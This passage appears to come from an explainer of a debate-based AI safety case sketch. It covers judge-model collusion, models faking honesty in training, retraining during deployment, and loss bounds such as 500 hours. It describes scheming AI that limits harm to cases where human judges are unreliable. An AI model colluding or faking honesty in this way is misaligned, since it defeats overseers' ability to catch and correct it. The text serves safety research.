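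The judge is more vulnerable than the debaters, because a zero-sum reward between the debaters doesn't reward the model that stands in for human judges for accuracy. The safety case sketch considers that this model might collude with the system being trained. It proposes first showing that the model isn't capable of such deception, and second applying to the judge whatever methods prevent debaters from scheming.

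### After training ends

A model that was honest in training may behave differently in deployment, either because it faces unfamiliar questions or because it was only pretending to be honest. The safety case sketch proposes continuing to train the model throughout deployment. Its example is an AI company that uses the system for its own AI research. One copy advises researchers but can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection for about 12 hours, doing work that would take humans one to two weeks, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

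The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and they regularly retrain the system with the same rewards as before. The company uses the agent's final research report only if it survives several separate debates. Like a majority vote, this check guards against the judge's random errors but not against systematic ones.

The system can still make mistakes between updates, so the plan depends on each mistake doing little damage. If one bad decision could waste at most ten hours of work and the developers retrained the system after every 50 decisions, at most 500 hours could be lost before the next correction.

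Retraining also corrects only the errors that debate detects. A scheming system could confine its harmful actions to cases where the human judgement at the end of the debate is unreliable, and several such actions together might cause serious damage. The plan fails where a single action could be disastrous, because the correction would come too late. In those cases, a developer would need to show in advance that the system wasn't faking honesty, and the sketch has only initial ideas for how to do that.
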